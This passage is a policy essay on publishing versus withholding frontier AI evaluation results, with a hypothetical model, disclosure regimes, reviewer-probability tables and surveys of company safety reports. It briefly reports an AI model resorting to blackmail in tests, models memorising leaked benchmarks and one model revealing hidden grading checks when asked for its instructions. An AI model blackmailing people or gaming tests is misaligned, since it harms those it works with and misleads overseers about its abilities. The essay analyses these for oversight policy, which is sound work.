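- **New capabilities.** When a developer first sees a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, the public should learn that the capability exists, though not how the developer achieved it. CAISI could make the announcement without naming the company.
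- **Intended behaviour.** Developers should publish the documents that describe how they want their models to behave, so that users can tell a fault from a design choice.
- **Safety cases.** Developers should publish these for scientists and the public to criticise, with redactions where necessary. No regulator would have to approve them.
- **Whistleblowers.** The law should protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

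Publishing safety cases would help most with catching errors, because it gives outsiders an argument to criticize. Announcing new capabilities would give the public information that the California and New York laws do not. In the Heron case, the public would learn that some company had a model above the company's own cyber threshold while the model was still in the laboratory.

In its August 2026 proposals on AI R&D automation, IFP gives another reason to publish. Outside experts could use the information to make their own forecasts, which would improve policy. IFP also notes that openness used to be normal in the industry. In 2020, for example, OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail. IFP expects rivals to gain little from general technical measurements, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know them already. That is plausible for industry-wide trends,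 but it would be a poor reason to publish Heron's firewall trick, which by assumption even the firewall's maker does not know.

The most radical proposal comes from AI 2040, a July 2026 plan by the AI Futures Project. This forecasting group has also published Kokotajlo's arguments for openness, so the proposal is not independent support for the 2024 measures. AI 2040 describes a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI development together, and compares four disclosure regimes for that purpose.

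| Regime | What leaves the research data centres | Algorithmic knowledge that would leak | Could the public judge safety cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, algorithms and experiments, but not model weights for the public | About 67% | Yes, very well |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, perhaps redacted; researchers, who come and go; weights, to secure sites that run the models | About 47% | Depends on the redactions |
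| Algorithmic security | Weights, to the same secure sites; researchers and auditors stay inside | About 14% | No |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nothing new | No estimate | No new ones needed |

The plan favours total research transparency, which covers nearly everything AI researchers do, far beyond evaluation results. The 67 percent is therefore not an estimate of what a company would give away by publishing its safety tests. The usual dispute over test results is about how much of an assessor's report the public should read, which is a question of filtered transparency.

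AI 2040 describes its percentages as very rough guesses by people who are not security experts, but they suggest that ordinary secrecy would have a limited effect. Filtering cuts the estimated leak by only 20 percentage points, mainly because researchers carry ideas out in their heads. Cutting it to 14 percent would require confining researchers to the site.

The plan also explains that publishing results, unlike inviting more experts, lets people whom no official would have thought to invite find flaws. If results go only to government, officials who need technical advice must ask employees of the company they are trying to regulate. Showing the results to academics and rival companies helps, because rivals have good reason to point out recklessness. But rivals share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry, and the government still has to choose the right academics.

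AI 2040 concedes that companies might stop looking for misbehaviour in their models if they could not hide what they found. This could happen just as easily under a narrower duty to publish evaluations, and outsiders cannot find errors in a test that nobody ran. A publication rule would work better if it also required developers to run specific tests.

### When many outsiders beat a few insiders

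Suppose Heron's 65 percent score is wrong because the scoring program counts some failed break-ins as successes. Five government reviewers have full access, and each has a 20 percent chance of noticing the flaw. The chance that all five miss it is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33 percent, so the chance that at least one notices is 67 percent. In general, *n* reviewers who each have a chance *p* of noticing a flaw will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

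Now suppose the company publishes the evidence and forty outsiders read it. They know less about Heron and have less time, so each has a 5 percent chance of catching an error. If heavy redactions hide most of the useful detail, each reader's chance falls to 1 percent.

| Who reviews the test | Chance for each reviewer | Chance that somebody catches the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 government reviewers | 20% | 67% |
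| 40 outsiders, full evidence | 5% | 87% |
| 40 outsiders, heavy redactions | 1% | 33% |
| Both groups, full evidence | 20% and 5% | 96% |
| Both groups, heavy redactions for outsiders | 20% and 1% | 78% |

With the full evidence, forty outsiders who each have a mediocre chance of finding an error are together more likely to find it than five officials who each have a good chance. With heavy redactions, the officials are twice as likely as the public to find it, although adding the public still raises the total chance from 67 to 78 percent. These numbers are invented, and a supporter of secrecy could point out that adding ten government reviewers would help slightly more than giving forty outsiders the full evidence. The comparison therefore depends partly on how many good reviewers a government can hire.

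How well outsiders can review a redacted report also depends on what the redactions remove. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports on chemical and biological tests and found all of them weak on examples of the test material and on detailed lists of the conditions that testers used to draw out a model's abilities. Example questions may be dangerous to publish, but a token budget or a number of attempts seldom is. A company that leaves out the budget or the number of attempts weakens outside review for little gain in safety.

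*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, suggests keeping a test's content private and publishing its design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works roughly this way. Hiding the questions keeps models from memorising them. GPT-4 seems to have memorised older programming-contest problems, since it solved ten out of ten of them and none of ten recent ones. But nobody can discover that an answer key wrongly rejects "5 dollars" without seeing the key, so someone trusted would still have to check the content.

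Scoring rules are harder to classify as public or private. Truong and colleagues list them with the private content in one place and with the public design in another. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a strong argument for making them public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), takes a similar position. It recommends as much transparency as possible and, at a minimum, disclosing a test's purpose, its method, the model's settings and the uncertainty in the result.

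The percentages in the table assume that one reviewer's failure to notice a flaw does not affect the next reviewer's chance of noticing it. Real reviewers, however, have often learned the same methods and read the same papers. Suppose the outsiders all miss the same half of flaws, and each has a 10 percent chance of noticing any of the others. Each outsider's average chance is still 5 percent, but the forty together now catch only 49 percent of flaws, and even a thousand could not catch more than 50 percent. A similar blind spot lowers the five officials' figure less, from 67 to 46 percent. Larger groups lose more because their extra members mostly find flaws that others have already found.

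The two groups together would then catch about 50 percent of flaws if they were blind to the same half, and 95 percent if they were blind to opposite halves. Kokotajlo predicts in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the study of safety cases and models. Even if he is right, the gain depends more on how differently the new reviewers think than on how many there are.

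Many of the forty outsiders may not read the report at all. If only ten read it closely, the group's chance of catching the flaw falls from 87 to 40 percent. The DeepMind review of one safety case took about four person-months, and few people will do that much work unpaid for every model. Publication probably works best for prominent models and surprising claims, and may do very little for a routine update.

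Outsiders will also report flaws that do not exist. If each of the forty has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm about a sound test, there is an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a check of five widely used safety benchmarks, shows how reviewers go wrong. The researchers found a series of failures in their own checking process, each of which would have materially changed their main findings if they had missed it. A government that publishes its results therefore still needs expert staff to sort the good criticisms from the bad ones.

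### Secrecy and political power

Some people would want results published even if official reviewers never missed anything. Ball and Kokotajlo warned in 2024 that companies might build world-changing systems that only they and a few senior officials knew about. They called this a power imbalance "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government". Kokotajlo later added that secrecy can hide information from everyone except the adversary it is aimed at, as when the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

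This argument became more pressing in August 2026, when the White House finished its confidential framework for testing frontier models. Even the threshold for which models it covers is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In September, 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked the president to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that officials may have to withhold some parts, and add that a rulebook known only to the largest developers puts smaller ones at a disadvantage.

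A group of senators made a similar request in August. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks for the public process and standards the administration uses when it decides to restrict a model, with a classified annex if necessary. Both letters object to secret rules. Publishing the rules would largely answer that objection, and neither letter asks the government to publish test results.

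Publishing the rules but not the scores would not settle whether officials apply the rules fairly. If the government announced a limit of 60 percent on a cyber test but kept every score secret, it could restrict Heron at 65 percent and approve a friendlier company's model at 70 without anyone outside knowing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism whether officials approve a model or block it, as they did when they imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The worry is stronger because CAISI was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

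Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the government may not have much to hide yet, and that the tests mainly give it a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would reasonably want to keep private. That would be a fair defense of secrecy if officials only examined the models, but once they also restrict some of them, the companies and their customers are entitled to an explanation.

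The public would need to know the rule, the decision on each model and the score behind it to spot favouritism. It would need only a short announcement, of the kind Ball and Kokotajlo proposed, to know that a powerful system exists inside a company. Neither purpose requires publishing Heron's 40 tasks, its transcripts or the firewall trick. Finding the fault in Heron's scoring program requires much more of the evidence, so the case for publishing technical detail has to rest mainly on error-checking.

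A published score doesn't protect against favouritism if officials can alter it, so somebody independent has to compare it with the underlying evidence. A court, a congressional committee or an outside auditor could do that in confidence. But if each of them lacks access or depends on the officials it is supposed to check, publishing more of the evidence may be the only way to find out whether officials have altered the scores.

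## Reasons to keep results within government, and the replies

People who want less published can accept that outsiders catch errors and still argue that publishing some results would do more harm than leaving those errors uncaught. They have six main objections to publication, and each would justify a different amount of secrecy. A good reason to hide Heron's firewall trick may not justify hiding its 65 percent score, and a reason to keep the score from the public may not justify showing it only to officials.

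### Dangerous details

An information hazard is a risk that comes from true information reaching people who can misuse it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, from general ideas that a skilled person could develop without further help. A test report can contain either. If testers remove a model's safeguards and ask it dangerous biology questions, the transcripts may contain correct answers. Heron's nine firewall transcripts contain an attack that works today.

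The testers' techniques can also be hazardous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more of those capabilities could be sensitive to share. Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, because a government that has kept too much secret can release it later, but nobody can withdraw a published attack.

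This is a strong argument for withholding transcripts but a weak one for withholding scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much language models help beginners with biology tasks that have both good and harmful uses. It reported overall results, left out anything that could serve as instructions, and argued that hiding the finding would have held back the safeguards that the finding showed were needed. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risk, did much the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After a week with pre-release versions whose biology filters were off, it reported that the model beat every human expert score on its tests of biological knowledge, which is alarming but gives a would-be attacker no answers.

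Withholding details can also do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and said that existing antitoxins did not work against it. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. The secrecy had delayed this correction, and people may have worried about an untreatable poison for longer than necessary.

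The gaps in AI companies' biology reports cause a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that outsiders can clearly interpret only the results of standard question-and-answer benchmarks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive material that is not central to the results. Redaction works well for Heron's firewall trick, because readers can judge the 65 percent figure without knowing how the trick works. It works less well when the dangerous answer is itself the evidence that the model is dangerous.

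Sending details of the trick only to government could even be the wrong remedy, because the firewall's maker needs them more than any official does. An intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks might prefer that the maker never learn them.

### Unwanted attention

Even if the report contains nothing new, it could help an attacker by pointing to the most promising method among thousands. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. A government that announces its greatest weakness saves an adversary part of the search for it.

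Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples that offer some support for this argument, neither of which involved anyone publishing a method. They cite evidence that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own biological weapons programme. They also cite Japan, which took the international ban on biological weapons in the 1920s as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful.

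The argument has no obvious stopping point. If saying "models are getting better at biology" is hazardous, then so are congressional hearings, most newspaper coverage and the safety frameworks that both state laws require. Any attacker who reads the news already knows that AI might help. A report that a model has crossed a biology threshold draws little more attention, but a report that names a poorly protected model and the kind of attack it helps with most might draw much more.

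Lewis and colleagues distinguish these cases by the type of attacker. A few sophisticated attackers, such as hostile states, probably know or can work out whatever is easy to discover, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. But when there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an easy insight may give them an idea they would never have had. By this reasoning, attention hazards matter more for crimes that an amateur could commit than for attacks that need a state's resources.

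Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A company that publishes detailed biology results for five models and then withholds them for the sixth shows attackers which model to try. If the company decided before running each test what it would publish, it would avoid this and would also find it harder to drop an embarrassing result.

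### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Industry's most developed answer to both kinds of hazard is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which sorts the contents of a biology evaluation by who should see them.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | Research question and field; general methods; participants' expertise; models tested; example tasks; how testers analysed the data; main findings; limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
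| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Full descriptions of how an attack might unfold; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results; techniques for drawing out more ability |
| 3. Private | The developer and others responsible for guarding against the risk, including government agencies "when appropriate" | Specific weaknesses of a model; training data; private test sets |

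The public tier still includes one example question with the hazardous parts removed, the model's accuracy, and its general risk level before and after safeguards. Specific weaknesses can move from the private tier to the public one once the developer has fixed them, or after a set time such as 12 months.

By default, the brief would share information with a wider group only when there is "high confidence" that wider circulation will not create a hazard, so doubt counts in favour of secrecy. For example, many of the experts consulted wanted techniques for drawing out a model's abilities to be public, but there was no consensus, so the brief put the techniques in the second tier. It does allow a public report to give the hours spent on them or the general approach.

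A precautionary rule makes sense when publishing is irreversible. But the brief does not require equal confidence that withholding a result is harmless, and the botulinum case suggests that withholding sometimes causes harm.

The results can also change the tier. Eight of the 18 kinds of information in the scheme, including the main findings, carry a warning about this. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like an overall risk level. The brief reports that some experts want more openness than usual for claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability.

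There are good reasons to publish more detail about models found safe than about models found dangerous. Wrongly calling a model safe is the more harmful mistake, so claims of safety need the closest checking, and a test that found no danger reveals less that could be misused. But readers would get the most detail about the models that worry them least, and few outsiders could tell if the company had overstated a danger or restricted the wrong model.

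The Forum's members are the companies whose models undergo these tests, and the brief describes its tiers as the members' preliminary thinking. They have a commercial interest in saying little about a model that did badly, and the brief lets the teams that run the evaluations decide what counts as a hazard. This is a reason to involve somebody else in that decision, but not to dismiss the scheme, which asks for more than many system cards contain. SecureBio identifies hazards from an existing list of topics that models should refuse, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and government. It also states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it does not let developers remove unfavourable findings.

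Even under the Forum's cautious default, nothing goes to government alone. Officials share access to the second tier with researchers and rival companies, and to the third with the developer.

### Test questions that end up in training data

Publishing Heron's 40 tasks could ruin them as a test, since later models may learn the answers in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the clearest evidence yet that this happens. The researchers gave four publicly available models a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some then reproduced other questions from the benchmark word for word, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, and copied a typo from one of the official solutions. When the researchers marked every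 leaked question wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions without relying on memorized answers.

Hidden scoring criteria can leak as well. One task in a test for AI agents asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The grading program checks that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention the ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges. This limits the previous section's case for publishing scoring rules. A tester can safely publish how it counts attempts in which a model cheats, but it should not publish the specific checks its grading program runs on each task.

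Contamination has already led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on one important test, a set of 500 programming problems it had published 18 months earlier. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company examined could reproduce details of some of the problems or their official solutions. OpenAI had been using tests of this kind to track progress under its safety framework.

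How memorisation affects safety depends on the kind of test. If a model has memorised Heron's 40 tasks, it looks more dangerous than it is, and the company may restrict it unnecessarily. But a model that has memorised a published list of harmful questions, and learned to refuse only those, looks safer than it is. The second error is much worse, so the case for secrecy is stronger for tests of safeguards.

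Test questions can be protected without hiding scores or involving a government. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions private tests run by a trusted third party, but favours releasing questions in a form that models cannot learn from. SecureBio shares some of its tasks with nobody and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It also plants unique strings of text in its tests to help it search for leaks, and reports only overall results so that developers cannot work on particular questions.

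Developers could also take more care with their training data. Publication makes contamination possible, but how bad it gets depends largely on how developers handle that data. The same 20 benchmarks were available to everyone, yet DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points when the researchers removed credit for leaked questions.

### Rivals abroad and classified knowledge

A detailed record of what American models can do would show a foreign intelligence service which company's model is most worth stealing and which attacks to prepare for. Bostrom observes that showing something is possible can be enough to encourage others to try it, as with the atomic bomb. A government might therefore want to keep even a score without details secret for as long as it can.

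Some tests also depend on secrets. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires a grader who knows the right answers, many of which are classified. Even telling the developer which of the model's answers were correct would disclose them. The total score may be safe to release if the model got some questions right and some wrong, but if it scored 20 out of 20, anyone with the transcripts would know that all 20 answers are correct.

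The best argument for giving results only to government is that some tests use classified knowledge, which no private company or academic may legally see. But most of the tests described so far do not use it. UK AISI built Zero Energy around an invented company and published the scores of two American models tested with their safeguards off. The British government evidently thought that warning defenders was worth any serious advantage the scores might give a rival power.

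Secrecy about scores also doesn't last long, because once a model is on sale, a foreign government can buy access and run its own tests. It can't easily test the version without safeguards, so the pre-mitigation score still has some intelligence value after release. A general statement that the model has crossed a cyber threshold has very little intelligence value by then, especially if the company then limits who may use the model.

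A government could reasonably wait a few weeks to announce that a model has crossed a threshold while it warns hospitals or power companies. A permanent ban on such announcements would be harder to defend, because the people at risk from a new kind of attack are mostly outside government, and foreign rivals may need the announcement least.

### Commercial secrets

A company may spend heavily on techniques that its competitors would copy if they could. A full evaluation report might reveal how the company trained its model, how much computing power it used, or when it plans to release the next one. A company that publishes these details puts itself at a disadvantage, because its rivals can use them without publishing anything in return.

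In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considers eight kinds of information that companies could disclose before they train a model. The easiest to disclose is who will test the model and how long they will have. Companies include this in system cards anyway, so it is unlikely to be a commercial secret. For security measures, a company can tell the public whether its protection meets its commitments and give the details only to trusted recipients, such as its home government.

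For five of the eight kinds, including training dates, computing power and the expected level of capability, Belfield concludes that somebody must weigh the commercial cost against the benefit to society. That is true, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. A figure for computing power, for example, could help rivals estimate a company's costs and help the public estimate how capable the next model will be. Under the Seoul commitments the company makes the decision, and it will naturally give more weight to the commercial cost.

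Trade secret claims are easier to judge for evaluation results than for training plans. Companies already publish scores on coding benchmarks when they release a model. If 80 percent on a programming test can go in the launch announcement, it is hard to see why 65 percent on a break-in test would be a trade secret. Publishing the break-in score may well embarrass the company and hurt sales, but that doesn't make the score a trade secret.

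Kolt and colleagues propose "differential disclosure", which means giving each recipient only the information it needs. An incident report would describe how someone misused a model but leave out the model's design, training methods, computing power and data. Developers could report a dangerous capability to some government agencies but not others. Government would know which developer a report came from, but versions for rival companies and outside experts could omit the name. An expert might still guess it from the tests.

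Sharing results privately among a few developers protects secrets quite well, but Belfield notes that companies exchanging sensitive commercial information this way may run into competition law. Publishing the information or giving it to a government should raise no such concern.

### The incentive not to look

Kolt and colleagues share the worry in AI 2040 that requiring developers to publish bad news may deter some of them from looking for it. Hostile press coverage can add to the deterrent. Anthropic's published reports of Claude resorting to blackmail in tests drew a good deal of it, and other companies may have noticed.

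*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can pay to learn how risky their products are. For any given amount of knowledge, consumers are better off if firms must disclose it. But firms acquire more knowledge when disclosure is voluntary, because they can stay silent about bad findings. This effect is sometimes large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society.

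In this example, which uses invented numbers, Heron's developer can run a careful safety test for $2 million and thinks there is an even chance that the result will be bad. Publishing a good result would bring in $10 million in extra sales, and publishing a bad one would lose $10 million. Staying silent would have no effect, because customers can't tell whether a silent company has tested. For the same price, the company could instead run a careless test that reports danger only 10 percent of the time.

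| Rule | Careful test | Careless test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company may hide bad results | +$3m | +$7m | $0 |
| It must publish the result of any test it runs | −$2m | +$6m | $0 |
| It must test and publish, or pay a $5m fine | −$2m | +$6m | −$5m |
| The same, and it must also publish its methods, so customers ignore good news from careless tests | −$2m | −$3m | −$5m |

If careful tests were the only kind available, the company would test when it could hide bad results and stop once it had to publish them. A rule that only requires disclosure therefore rewards ignorance, because a company can avoid the consequences of bad results by not testing. A duty to test removes that reward, because not testing would then cost the company $5 million.

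Careless testing is the harder problem because it is the most profitable choice under each of the first three rules, including the voluntary one. Only the last rule makes careful testing the company's best option, because it requires more disclosure. The example assumes customers can recognise a careless test from its published description, which in practice would take expert readers. A regulator could instead set minimum standards for tests, or have somebody other than the developer run them.

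Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require testing, public reports and outside evaluators. The company's draft bill also includes the reports and evaluators. A published summary of results might not describe the methods well enough for readers to spot a careless test, so much would depend on the evaluators.

Liability can also change the incentive. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found in an earlier version of their model that the choice of disclosure rule then doesn't matter, because the firm bears the cost of the risk whether or not customers know about it. This is less reassuring for frontier AI, because a catastrophe could cost more than the developer could ever pay.

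Sending bad results to government in confidence would not remove a company's incentive to avoid looking for them if officials can use them to block a release. An expected loss of $10 million from a restriction discourages looking as much as an expected loss of $10 million in sales. Confidentiality helps only if it comes with lenient treatment, such as the limits on enforcement in the AI Incident Reporting Act or the legal protections that Kolt and colleagues propose for companies that report.

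### What each objection would justify withholding

The six objections cover quite different parts of a report.

| Objection | Test items and transcripts | Methods | Scores | The fact that a model crossed a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous details | Withhold the hazardous ones | Withhold attack and elicitation techniques | Publish | Publish |
| Unwanted attention | Withhold | Withhold detailed attack scenarios | Delay if they single out a poorly protected model | Publish, perhaps after a short delay |
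| Contamination | Withhold while in use | Publish, apart from the checks on each task | Publish as totals | Publish |
| Rivals and classified knowledge | Withhold if classified | Withhold if classified | Sometimes withhold | Delay at most |
| Commercial secrets | Withhold if proprietary | Withhold training details | Publish | Publish |
| Incentive not to look | No reason to withhold | Publish | Publish, with a duty to test | Publish, with a duty to test |

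Almost every objection to publication gives some reason to keep test items private, but none gives a lasting reason to hide the fact that a model crossed a threshold. That fact is close to the minimum a company could usefully disclose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that if a company announced only that a review had taken place, outsiders would learn nothing about what the review found.

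Only the objection about classified knowledge supports sending results to government alone, and it applies to a fairly small group of tests. Unfixed weaknesses should be reported to whoever can fix them, often a private company. To avoid contamination, the tester must keep its questions private, but it need not be a public body. Commercial secrets justify redacting the public version and showing officials the full one. The last three concerns support redacting results or limiting them to a small group of readers, which may include both government and others.

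The company that decides what to redact may also have something to hide. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that exceptions for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity" and proposes a procedure to prevent this. A small committee, including a reviewer with no connection to the work, would have to describe who could misuse the material and how likely that is, consider whether a partial release would be safe enough, and set a date to revisit the decision. Its members would sign their names in a public log. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a committee with at least half new members would then review it.

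In the Heron case, the log would show that the company had withheld some transcripts, who had agreed to this and when they would review the decision. It would not name the firewall. Criminals might guess that the transcripts contained something valuable, which is a small attention hazard, but they would not know which product to attack. When the review date arrived, outsiders could ask whether the maker had fixed the flaw and, if so, why the transcripts were still secret.

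## What studies of published safety reports have found

Most objections to publication don't apply to a company's scores or a fair description of its methods. Several research groups have measured how much companies release, mainly by scoring their system cards and safety frameworks from 2024 and 2025, before California's law took effect. Outsiders have also looked for mistakes in published results or tracked what companies did after a tester reported a problem.

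### Scores with and without safeguards

In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI, surveyed what six developers had published about their models' dangerous abilities. They found that the developers rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards, had no standard methods, and often published results too vague to guide policy.

| Developer and model | Published results without safeguards | Published results with safeguards |
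|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Scores | Scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Capability tests; a statement that refusals had become more frequent, without rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which could refer to either version | The same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | None | A brief check of requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
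| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

Even the companies that tested unprotected models described them vaguely. Anthropic did not say how often its "low-refusal" version refused. Meta ran cyber tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. If the supposedly unprotected version of Heron refused 10 of its 40 tasks, its score would understate what a thief could do with the model, and readers would have no way of knowing.

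Bowen and colleagues read these reports without a formal scoring scheme, and the models are now old. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a later summary by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, adds that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1 either. Bowen and colleagues also complained that independent testers mostly examined models with safeguards on, perhaps because companies would not supply any others. That complaint is now partly out of date, because by 2026 both CAISI and UK AISI were testing models with safeguards off.

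Their proposal combines public disclosure with disclosure to government. Companies would have to give approved government bodies their results from before and after safeguards were added, and agencies would get the models without safeguards to check those results. A company would also announce whether a model had crossed a threshold and, where the details were too dangerous to publish, include a summary written by a government institute in its system card.

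This would be better than a vague sentence from the company, because someone independent would have seen the evidence. But the public would depend on the institute being willing and allowed to publish. If the institute stopped writing summaries, the results would go only to government, even though the rule hadn't changed.

### Biology reports and the STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a more exact standard for reports on chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, which the team settled on after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report should state, for example, how many questions the test had, which safeguards were on, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how human experts scored, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

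The standard measures only reporting, so a badly designed test could earn full marks if the company described it well. A developer can also leave out a hazardous detail and still get credit for the criterion if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as UK AISI, and includes that body's statement in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, and all three met to settle disagreements. They then gave the companies a chance to object.

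At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met the remaining seven, even in part. Each report fell well short of 16 criteria on any single test. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long biorisk questions. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

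The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report was probably worse. However, the companies wrote them before the standard existed. Most of the details missing from one report had appeared in a competitor's, which makes it hard to argue that publishing such details is dangerous or commercially ruinous.

Missing context can change what a score appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, suggesting no improvement. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

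OpenAI hadn't hidden anything, since its report named the version it used and SecureBio published its recommendation later. The easier version may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models. Still, SecureBio, an outsider, found an increase in a dangerous ability that OpenAI's published test had missed. It could do this without OpenAI's transcripts because it owned the questions and could use the models.

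Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and its chart showed steady improvement. The researchers added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have equalled them on the others. Their comparison was also flawed, because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

Anthropic described a private test of Claude Opus 4 with 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. One redacted example would have let outsiders tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan, which matters a great deal for judging the risk.

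### What companies promise and what they publish

Companies also make promises in their safety frameworks about who will see their results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, and loses marks for phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores.

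Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. These totals cover topics ranging from computer security to the role of the board, so they are a poor measure of disclosure. Two of the 65 criteria are more useful, one on telling the public about risks and one on sharing information with governments and other companies.

| Company | Telling the public | Sharing with governments and other companies |
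|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 90% |
| Amazon | 50% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 50% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or less on sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic scored 90 percent because it promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard set. OpenAI promised to publish quite a lot, including test results and the reasons for its major deployment decisions, but did not specify what it would share with governments.

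OpenAI scored 10 because it promised little, though in practice it has let both CAISI and UK AISI test its products. xAI scored 75 percent for its promises to the public, but it released Grok 4 without a system card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

Companies can also weaken their commitments. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August the wording had changed to "we may notify". In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework scored here and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it published its reasons at length.

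All twelve companies also scored zero on a further criterion because none promised to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and publish them without interference. Someone reading a favourable outside review therefore can't rule out, from the framework alone, that the company suppressed an unfavourable one.

SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped G42 write its framework. That framework came third overall and tied for first on sharing with governments. The researchers disclosed SaferAI's help and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

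*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they had made public, using 100 indicators. IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. IBM does not compete at the frontier, so its score cannot settle whether a company with alarming results could be as open without serious harm to itself.

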